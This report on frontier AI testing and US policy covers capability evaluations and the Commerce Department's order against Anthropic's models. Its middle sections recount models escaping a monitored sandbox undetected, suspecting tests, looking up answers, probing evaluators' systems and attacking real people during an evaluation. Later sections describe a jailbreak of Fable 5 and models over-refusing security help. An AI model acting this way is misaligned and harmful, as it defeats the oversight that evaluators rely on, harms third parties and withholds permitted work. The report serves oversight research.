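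Cantwell's version would require much more work. It would add testing on biology and nuclear weapons, which needs cleared specialists from other agencies, and every new safeguard or major update could require another test. If testers also had to follow training runs, they would have to work at each company for months at a time. No published figure indicates that CAISI could do this now. The laboratories have enough scientists to help, but those scientists already have other work, and someone would have to pay for their time.

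Hiring may be harder than finding the money. In its cost model, IFP assumes a salary of about $195,000, which is near the top of the ordinary civil service scale, and concedes that senior researchers would need more. The government has special pay authorities for such people, and Kupor, as head of the personnel office, is in a good position to push for their use. The laboratories can hire more easily because contractors run nearly all of them and can pay outside the civil service scale. Neither the civil service nor the laboratories can offer shares in an AI company, though both can offer work that no company can. Experts still have some reason to hesitate, because they saw one director leave after four days and another after three months, and they might not be allowed to publish.

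Congress could make the job more secure by writing the center into law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill, would do so and raise the center's budget to $20 million, a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. Legal status might matter less than it seems, though. The British institute has no direct regulatory power either, but it gives its findings to regulators and works closely with the country's cybersecurity agency. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, a position similar to what the White House says it wants for CAISI's officials. The American center would find it harder to show that contact with politics had not changed its findings, because the British institute still publishes its own.

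## How models are tested for cyber, biological and nuclear danger

Some tests of a frontier model measure what it can do by itself, such as breaking into a practice network. Others measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. For hacking, testers mostly let the model work alone, because an AI agent can carry out an attack on its own. For biological and nuclear weapons, they care more about uplift, because a person still has to do the physical work.

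CAISI has published little about leading American models since June, so most public detail comes from developers, tests of Chinese models, and Britain. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 frontier systems, including their abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

### Planted flaws and practice networks

The simplest hacking tests, such as ExploitGym, the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, give the model one program with a known flaw to exploit. Other tests also require the model to find the flaw. Some of these use flaws that developers have fixed but that weren't in the model's training data, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). The testers then know the right answer, and the model can't have memorized it.

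A real cyberattack takes many steps, and failure at any of them can end it. To measure how far a model can get, testers build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses along a path to a target. The model starts with access to one part of the network and must reach the target. Testers count how many steps it completes and how often it reaches the target.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used both methods. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. The two agencies published their results on 23 July, despite the reported order in June that CAISI stop publishing. They may have done so because the model was foreign and would soon be freely available anyway. They compared Kimi K3 with the leading closed American models and with GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. CAISI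 had judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out.

The agencies used ExploitBench to test how well the models could exploit 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. Carnegie Mellon University designed the benchmark to give credit for partial progress, starting with reaching the faulty code. The most serious outcome is running the attacker's own code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

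The range, called The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 had ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once. In earlier tests, the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven out of ten attempts.

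The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone first gave it access and directed it to attack. The test range has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route to the target that was built in on purpose. Success there doesn't show that the model could breach a bank with a competent security team, which would be considerably harder to attack.

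But the comparison with American models could mislead readers about how dangerous each model is to the public. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, much as OpenAI had done for ExploitGym, but customers get those models with safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. An attacker without special access might therefore get more help from Kimi K3, even though it is the weaker model.

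To compare models over time, CAISI combines their results on different tests into a single score that accounts for each task's difficulty. A model with a 400-point lead has ten times the odds of solving a task, so it should succeed about 91 percent of the time on a task where the weaker model has an even chance. Kimi K3's score had a wider margin of error than the others because it depended on ExploitBench alone. Ten attempts at the range are also too few for a precise estimate, since one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

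AISI also estimates a time horizon for hacking, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. In February it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and two models released in the spring, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, beat that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Their results were so close to perfect that the tests were becoming too easy to measure their ability. A newer version of Mythos later completed all of AISI's attack simulations, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports.

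A test that the best models all pass is still good enough for deciding which models the June order covers, which requires only a threshold. But it can't show how much more dangerous a new model is than the last one, which a hospital or a power company would want to know. To measure that, testers have to keep building harder cyber ranges, preferably with defenders in them.

### Biology, from written questions to the laboratory

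Testers in biology usually start with written questions, such as why a laboratory procedure failed, and compare the model's score with those of human experts. These tests are quick and cheap, and an agency can repeat them on every new model. Chemistry has similar tests. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge a model's risk in chemistry. It was the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

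Leading models already outscore experts on several biology benchmarks. This shows that the models contain the knowledge, but a novice might not know what to ask or might lack the manual skill to follow the answer.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) deals with the problem of knowing what to ask. Novices answered biology benchmarks with either AI models or the ordinary internet. AI raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, or about three and a half times. The paper's higher figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds. On one long virology task, the group with AI did no better. Both groups had received the most important paper on the subject, so there was little left to search for. Part of the danger may therefore come from how well models find and combine published work, more than from anything secret they know.

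Another method is expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help out of a model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of a test by Anthropic. Teams worked with Claude Mythos 5.2 for 16 hours on hard technical problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and another about rare earths, and graders scored their reports. The graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished in time without it. Yet no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate how new its ideas were. The time savings are only estimates by people who knew the teams had used AI, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison with teams that worked without it.

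Anthropic uses such results to place each model against two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report released with the model in September, Anthropic judged with some uncertainty that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It made the same judgment three weeks later in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, partly because that model had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

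Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but he complains that Anthropic hasn't explained what score would have met that threshold. He also doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. His first complaint is a good argument for an outside tester, because a federal agency could set the passing score before it saw any results. This would take the agency almost no effort, but a company with a launch date would find it hard to do credibly.

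A trial in a real laboratory is the closest thing to a direct test of biological uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the largest public one. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody got any human guidance beyond training in safety and in using AI.

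Four people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five in the internet group, which did not have AI (6.6 percent). Because so few people succeeded, the 95 percent interval is wide. It runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate, so AI could have seriously hindered people or more than doubled their chances.

The signs that AI helped were somewhat clearer in partial progress. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and its success rate in growing cells was 69 percent, against 55 percent for the other group. It was also further along at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, though the interval again includes no effect. The models often suggested the wrong materials, and both groups named YouTube as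 their most helpful resource.

The trial is good evidence that high scores on written tests did not translate into laboratory skill in mid-2025, but it can't be relied on for models released since, including Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic itself says could help with a known weapon.

### How many people an uplift study needs

A study can easily miss a real danger. Suppose testers recruit 120 people, give half of them a new model, and set everyone the same harmless laboratory task. Without AI, 12 of 60 people succeed (20 percent), compared with 21 of 60 (35 percent) with the model. The model appears to add 15 percentage points to the success rate.

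Some of that difference could be luck, because one group may happen to include more people with steady hands. Statisticians measure how much luck could matter with the standard error. For two groups of *n* people with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, it is approximately

√[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* ]

With these numbers, the standard error is about 8 points. The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the result, so it runs from about −1 to 31 points. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95 percent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference.

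The interval includes both zero and an uplift of 30 points, so the study can't rule out either. Someone deciding whether to release the model should worry more about the possible 30-point uplift. A company could accurately report that it found no statistically significant uplift, but that would be misleading.

With 200 people per group and the same success rates, the standard error falls to about 4.4 points and the interval runs from about 6 to 24 points. This result shows that the model helps, though not precisely how much. If the true uplift is 15 points, a study with 60 people per group has slightly less than an even chance of detecting it, and one with 200 per group has about a 93 percent chance.

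A model's effect is harder to detect when few people succeed at the task, as in difficult laboratory work. By the same arithmetic, if 5 percent of people succeed without AI, a study needs about 430 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting that a model has doubled the success rate. Hong and colleagues had fewer than 80 per group.

The government's 30-day window under the June order is long enough for some tests and far too short for others. The Kimi K3 results came out a week after the model did. The laboratory work in the trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks, not counting recruitment or analysis. Even the 90 days in the order's abandoned draft would have left only about five weeks for everything else.

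Agencies could avoid this problem by running trials all year on models that are already available. When a new model arrived, testers would use the 30 days for written questions and expert teams, to see how much more capable it was than a model whose uplift they had already measured in a trial. This is less reliable than a trial of the new model, because a small gain on a written test might reflect exactly the help a novice needs to get past the hardest step. But it is feasible, and for a closed model a larger trial could continue after the release.

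Trials also become outdated while researchers are still writing them up. Wani (2026), in *AI RCTs Are Booming*, points out that randomized trials are difficult to run on a technology that keeps changing and that more and more people already use. Growing use weakens the comparison group. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, four people in the internet group admitted to using AI tools occasionally, even though the researchers had blocked those tools on the study's computers. Excluding those four didn't change the conclusions, but people who work without AI will be harder to find every year.

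It is also increasingly unclear which tools the comparison group should get. Uplift means improvement over the tools people would otherwise use, and those now include capable open-weight models. A new model will seem to add little if the comparison group gets one of these, but may seem very dangerous if the group gets only a search engine. Comparing against an open-weight model is better for deciding about a single release, since it shows what that release would change. However, it could also let the danger grow in small steps that each look acceptable next to the last.

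CAISSI has not yet finished its own advice on such studies. On 24 November 2026 it published a draft for public comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, in which "SI" stands for super intelligence. Comments close on 22 February, ten days after the Super Intelligence Force's report on AI risks is due. When the center asked for comments on an earlier draft about automated tests, CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it acknowledged that consistent practices for evaluating AI were "only beginning to emerge." This is a reason for some caution about Cantwell's plan, since federal experts know a lot about weapons but are still working out how to measure what a model adds.

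### Nuclear weapons

Testers can't run a trial in which novices try to build a nuclear bomb, so they rely almost entirely on expert judgment. Weapons specialists with security clearances question the model in a secure setting and judge its answers. They can tell the company which subjects need stronger safeguards without explaining why.

Anthropic has worked since 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department branch that oversees the weapons laboratories. In August 2025 the company announced that they had built a filter to separate worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones, such as questions about medicine or energy policy. The filter was right 96 percent of the time in preliminary tests.

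That figure describes only the filter and doesn't measure what Claude could contribute to a weapon if someone got around it. The government would probably have to classify a detailed assessment of that, because explaining why a response was dangerous could confirm that it was correct. Cantwell's claim that AI increases access to dangerous knowledge is therefore hard for outsiders to check in the case of nuclear weapons.

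The experts also have no comparison group, so they must estimate what a determined person could find without the model. Specialists may be bad at this because they have forgotten what beginners find difficult. A second team that searched only public sources, without seeing the model's answers, would provide at least a rough comparison.

### Models that look weaker or stronger than they are

A model may fail a test for dangerous capabilities but succeed with better instructions, more tools or more time. AISI's February estimate of the hacking time horizon used a limit of 2.5 million tokens, while the Kimi K3 test allowed 100 million per attempt, forty times as many. A well-funded attacker can use even more. To get more out of the models, testers give them search tools and larger token budgets, and repeat each task.

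Refusals can also hide an ability. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published that December, draws on its testing of models before release. In one experiment, models tried to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitoring program watched their actions but not their written reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) gives the results. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, still refused in 64 percent of runs. When it did try to escape the weakest sandbox, it got out without setting off an alarm 45 percent of the time, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models.

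If the refusal rate was about the same on that sandbox, about 16 percent of all runs ended in an undetected escape. This figure better reflects how the model behaves when it is free to refuse. Testers looking for dangerous abilities should report the 45 percent first, because it better shows what could happen if somebody found a way around the refusals.

Scores can also be too high. When CAISI's staff read the records of earlier hacking tests, they found that some models had looked up the answers online. NIST reports three such cases for OpenAI's GPT-5 and one for its o3 model on a set of 40 tasks. AISI looks for cheating with an automated monitor, which it tuned to reduce false alarms and checked against examples that people had found by hand. It treats the resulting rates as minimums because the monitor may miss some cases. In one test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to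 complete, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert.

Attackers have internet access, so a test without it doesn't resemble a real attack. AISI had therefore given its agents access, and in July some of them used it to act against real people who had nothing to do with the test. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October, after restricting internet access and adding live monitoring, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These precautions were clearly necessary, but they may make a clean result slightly less informative, because a model with restricted access can't do everything an attacker's model could.

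### Changes after the test

A test result applies to one version of a model with one set of safeguards, and both can change after the test. Anthropic, for example, sells one underlying model both as Claude Fable, which has stricter limits on biology and hacking, and as Claude Mythos, which has looser limits for vetted users. A test that found Fable safe would be weak evidence that Mythos is safe.

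Developers don't always send new versions to the same testers. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released the model in September without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. AISI's riskiest hacking tests were on hold at the time anyway, and it did test Mythos 5.2 before release. Nobody could have relied on AISI's results for an earlier Mythos to judge version 5.1. If hacking ability kept growing at the rate AISI estimated in February, the time horizon would increase by about 70 percent in 110 days, the interval between major models that Gomez and colleagues cite.

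Testers can check small changes to a model by repeating a short set of tests and comparing the scores with the previous version's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* goes further, arguing that tests before release should no longer be the main means of control. It recommends releasing a model in stages, monitoring how it behaves in use, and requiring fresh authorization at intervals. This makes sense for a closed model, whose developer can see how customers use it, but would do much less for an open-weight model, which people can run and retrain unmonitored on their own computers.

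### Models that suspect a test

Testers also have to consider whether a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception could appear harmless during an evaluation and act differently once in use, and that this will become harder to detect as models improve.

Recent models very often suspect that they are being tested. Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases in an AISI test before its release, 凤凰网 reports. An alignment evaluation examines whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for instance whether it respects limits on what it may do. This suspicion makes good behavior in such an evaluation weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere. The figure doesn't show that the model was sure it was in a test, that it changed its behavior 96 percent of the time, or that it deliberately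 did badly on a hacking or biology test.

To look for this inside the model, Anthropic's researchers read internal signals that seem to represent the idea of being tested, and a second system judged whether that idea had influenced the model's behavior. They found such a link in 43 percent of the records from one set of tests of Mythos 5.2, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives almost no indication of how the model's behavior changed or by how much. Government testers would need that information most. If a model only becomes slightly more polite when it suspects a test, the problem is minor, but if it stops breaking into computer systems, the test has failed at its main purpose.

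Testers can check whether a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test by running the same task with and without signs of a test. OpenAI did something similar and found that its agents wrote down much less of their reasoning when it told them that a monitor was watching. Testers can also make the setting more realistic, or rewind a conversation to a point before the model mentioned a test and continue differently. Researchers can also suppress the model's internal signal that it is being tested and see whether its behavior changes, but for that they need access to the model's inner workings, which outside testers often don't get.

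Testers currently learn a good deal from a model's written reasoning, but it is becoming less dependable. In AISI's experiments, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. Earlier models could do this only with problems that would take about 6 minutes. A model with this ability could also recognize that it is being tested without showing it in its written reasoning.

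Bad behavior in a test is informative even when the model suspects it is being tested. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the July incident, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a hacking evaluation. They found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that testers count such behavior as important evidence of a fault, whatever the model wrote about being in a simulation. A developer that wants to dismiss a bad result because the model "knew" it was in a test should have to show that the model was right to think so.

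## What the government can do when a model fails a test

A bad test result protects people only if someone acts on it. De Mooy proposes that every government review end in one of five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited access, a fixed-length delay while testers gather more evidence, or a restriction under a named law. A company can accept any of these voluntarily, but if it refuses, officials need the legal power to impose the outcome.

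| Source of power | What it could support | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Any outcome the company accepts | The company can refuse |
| Export-control law | Conditions, limited access, delay or prohibition for foreign users | Doesn't cover Americans, and may not cover remote use of a model |
| Defense Production Act | Compulsory reports of test results | Gives no clear power to stop a release |
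| Procurement | Conditions on what the government buys | Leaves sales to the public alone |
| A new statute | All five outcomes | Congress has to pass it, and the Constitution may limit bans on publishing a model |

The June order's firmest consequences are for criminals who use AI. The order tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

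The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put defense orders ahead of private ones and collect information from industry. President Biden used it in his 2023 order on AI to make developers report the results of safety tests on their largest models. A president could do that again, which would at least make reporting mandatory instead of voluntary. But Congress wrote the act mainly to get goods produced, so it is a poor legal basis for keeping a product off the market.

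The government could refuse to buy a model that fails a test, but it is currently using its purchasing power for a different purpose. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), a presidential memorandum of 5 June requires agencies to drop vendors that repeatedly restrict lawful government use of their tools.

Existing law may be stronger for nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act lets the government ask a court to block the disclosure of classified weapon designs, as it did in 1979 to stop a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb. The law might also cover a model that reliably produced such designs, though this would be a new use of it.

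### The order against Anthropic

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and a less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of partners doing defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It barred the company from giving foreign nationals access to either model without a license, even if they were in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the time to comply at roughly 90 minutes. The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

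The letter did not give details of the danger. The letter followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said it made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the jailbreak a narrow technique that had turned up minor, already known flaws, and argued that recalling models over such findings would stop nearly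 all new releases across the industry. Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could check it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated. The best argument for the government's position is that Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. A hole in Fable's safeguards could therefore have worse consequences than the same hole in a weaker model's. Outsiders can't judge whether this one did because, as the Center for Data Innovation points out, the government presented its evidence verbally.

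Fable 5 hadn't clearly failed a government test, either. Before its release, Anthropic had worked with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities at once.

### The talks and the terms

Lau and colleagues report that officials at first said they would allow the models back only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Security experts doubted that any company could promise this. The talks took place daily, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Fortune (2026) reports that Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, met Lutnick, while the chief executive, Dario Amodei, stayed in the background to reduce friction.

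On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of about 100 companies, federal agencies and national laboratories to use Mythos 5 again. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained under the order until 30 June, when Lutnick lifted the controls on both models after 18 days. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day, ending a 19-day public shutdown.

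In return, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. It also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. But the new filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

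The final letter lets Commerce bring the controls back if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides no hearing or appeal. Officials first demanded perfect safeguards and later accepted a repair for one technique, and another developer couldn't tell from the letters what standard its own model would have to meet.

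### Whether using a model counts as an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company privately that it now needs a license for a particular export. The department has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They take effect immediately, without the public comment period that a new rule normally requires.

The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The order covers every foreign national, including a Canadian programmer in Seattle, so that regulation is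 an odd basis for it.

It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. Under Commerce's rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But Anthropic's users never see the model's trained parameters, or weights. They send a question to Anthropic's servers and get an answer back. Commerce has advised companies since 2009 that using software remotely in the cloud isn't an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

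Commerce could reply that a foreign company can learn a lot about a model by asking it millions of questions and training its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this would be enough to make access an export. The rules don't treat showing foreigners an ordinary finished program as an export, even though they can reverse engineer it with effort. Rozenshtein considers the government's position plausible for some dangerous outputs, because the rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items.

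A customer with developers in Canada sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never decide the question. In November the department issued a rule on remote access, but it covers advanced chips in data centers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Even if the order was legal, it took both models away from Americans only because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. A company that can verify nationality could obey a similar order and keep selling to every American, including one who wants to attack a hospital. Export-control law is designed to keep technology from foreigners, so it can't give the government the general power over dangerous models that Cantwell's position implies.

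### The staged release of GPT-5.6

The government got OpenAI to limit the release of its next model without issuing an order. In late June, the White House offices of the national cyber director and the president's science adviser asked the company to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government asked an American developer to restrict a model before its release.

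OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, it opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 organizations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default, saying it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. OpenAI judged the model to be below the company's highest danger threshold for hacking. The model had found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but hadn't turned them into a complete attack by itself.

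Mills reports that OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions during CAISI's extra tests. Everyone got access on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Neither the government nor OpenAI has said what the tests found or whether a different result would have prolonged the wait.

The request was much gentler than the treatment of Anthropic. Customers lost nothing they already had, and testers got two weeks with a finished model. But it was also harder to contest, because a company can challenge an export order in court, while a request gives it no decision to appeal and no reasons to rebut.

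### The senators' letter and the government's defense

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House objected to this way of making decisions. They asked Lutnick whether other models had the same ability, whether Commerce had judged them by the same standard, and what would get the order lifted (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026).

On 3 August, Democratic senators Adam Schiff, Kirsten Gillibrand, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly sent nine questions to six senior officials (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). The senators accepted that the administration may have been responding to real dangers, but asked for its standards, its legal authority and the appeals open to a company. They also asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable ability, and what law lets officials demand changes to a model while hinting at export controls.

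The senators mainly argued that unpredictable decisions push customers toward Chinese models. They noted that one Chinese AI company's shares roughly doubled after the order against Anthropic, but this is weak evidence because share prices move for many reasons. Their stronger example is that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate because American models kept refusing to help. Those refusals came from the developers' own safeguards, but pressure like that on Anthropic gives developers a reason to make safeguards even stricter.

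Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, had already defended the government's decision to a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied acting on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive and said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. No other department had reviewed the letter beforehand, and he said none needed to, because "is informed" letters don't follow the same process as license applications.

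That answer explains how Commerce could act so fast. An official who believes a cyber weapon is in public hands has good reason not to wait for a committee. But the answer addresses only part of the legal basis. The House members had pointed out that the law on emerging technologies separately requires interagency review and public notice.

Kessler also said that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the June order. This is hard to reconcile with the White House's position that no company needs permission to release a model.

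### What better procedures would change

De Mooy's proposals would replace much of this discretion with rules. Reviews would have published triggers, and release would be the default when time ran out. A company would get written reasons for any restriction and a list of what it must do to have the restriction lifted, and it could appeal to a different authority. The public would learn that a restriction existed, how long it lasted and how it ended.

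The need for secrecy is a fairly weak objection to most of this. Officials can show the technical evidence privately to a company's security-cleared staff and publish a short statement that leaves it out. In the Anthropic case, the company and Amazon already knew about the jailbreak, so withholding the reasons from Anthropic protected very little.

A better objection is that officials may need to act quickly, since a hearing before every restriction could take longer than an attack. In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but must explain why, and the order normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. A statute could treat AI models similarly, letting officials restrict a model at once but requiring them to give reasons within a few days and then persuade someone independent that the restriction should continue.

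Under such a rule, Commerce could still have sent its letter on 12 June. The dispute would then have depended on whether other models on sale could find the same flaws and write the same code, which CAISI could probably have determined within days. If other models could, Commerce would have had to end the restriction or justify it with other evidence. If CAISI had found a broader vulnerability, Anthropic would have had a much weaker case for staying on the market.

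If a model can be released by default when the time limit expires, an understaffed agency might run out of time on a dangerous model, and a company could slow the testers down by answering questions late. The time limit should therefore pause until the company has supplied everything required. Officials should also still be able to act on new evidence after the release.

There are no published criteria for rating jailbreaks yet, but Anthropic has started drafting some with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The criteria would cover how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. A government that adopted such a scale should set the passing scores itself, because the companies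 drafting the scale sell the models it would be used to judge.

Rasser (2026) complains in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States lacks proportionate remedies. Fable 5 could have stayed online while Anthropic temporarily routed most security questions to a weaker model, as its filters already do with requests they block. Better procedures would also encourage companies to report problems. The Center for Data Innovation warns that companies may share less about vulnerabilities if doing so can lead to a recall.

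### Models that anyone can download

All these measures depend on a company controlling access to its model, and the developer of an open-weight model loses that control after release. An order to withdraw the model would take down the official download page but leave the copies people have already downloaded. Export-control law is also weaker here because it exempts software that is already widely available. Harvard Law Review connects that exemption to the First Amendment's protection of access to information, so even a new statute against publishing model weights would probably face a constitutional challenge.

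Ramzanali wants the government to test these models before release without banning them as a class, partly because they help people respond to intrusions. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM 5.2 against the July break-in, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run without another company's permission, as Lau and colleagues recount in their July roundup. More than 20 companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged the administration to preserve access to open-weight models. Amodei also opposes a categorical ban, but wants mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

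Open-weight models also limit how long restricting a closed model can delay public access to its abilities. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, how far open-weight models trail the best closed models in hacking ability. GPT-5.6 reached the public on 9 July, so if the gap holds, an open-weight model with similar abilities should appear between early January and early February 2027. Permanently withholding GPT-5.6 would therefore have delayed public access to those abilities by about half a year. The 13-day preview took up about 7 percent of that time, and the 19 days without Fable 5 equal about a tenth of it.

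Those figures are close to a maximum, because another closed model may catch up sooner. If GPT-5.5 could already do what the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do, the shutdown did not delay that particular danger. But restricting a closed model may slow its open rivals, because some of them are trained on its answers. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), however, argue that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading.

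Half a year is still useful if people use it to fix software flaws. In June CISA gave federal civilian agencies 72 hours to patch the most dangerous flaws, meaning those that attackers are already exploiting and can reach from the internet, exploit automatically, and use to take control of a system. A rural hospital with one technician will need far longer. Giving defenders early access is therefore one of the better mitigations for an open-weight model, provided its developer waits before publishing the weights.

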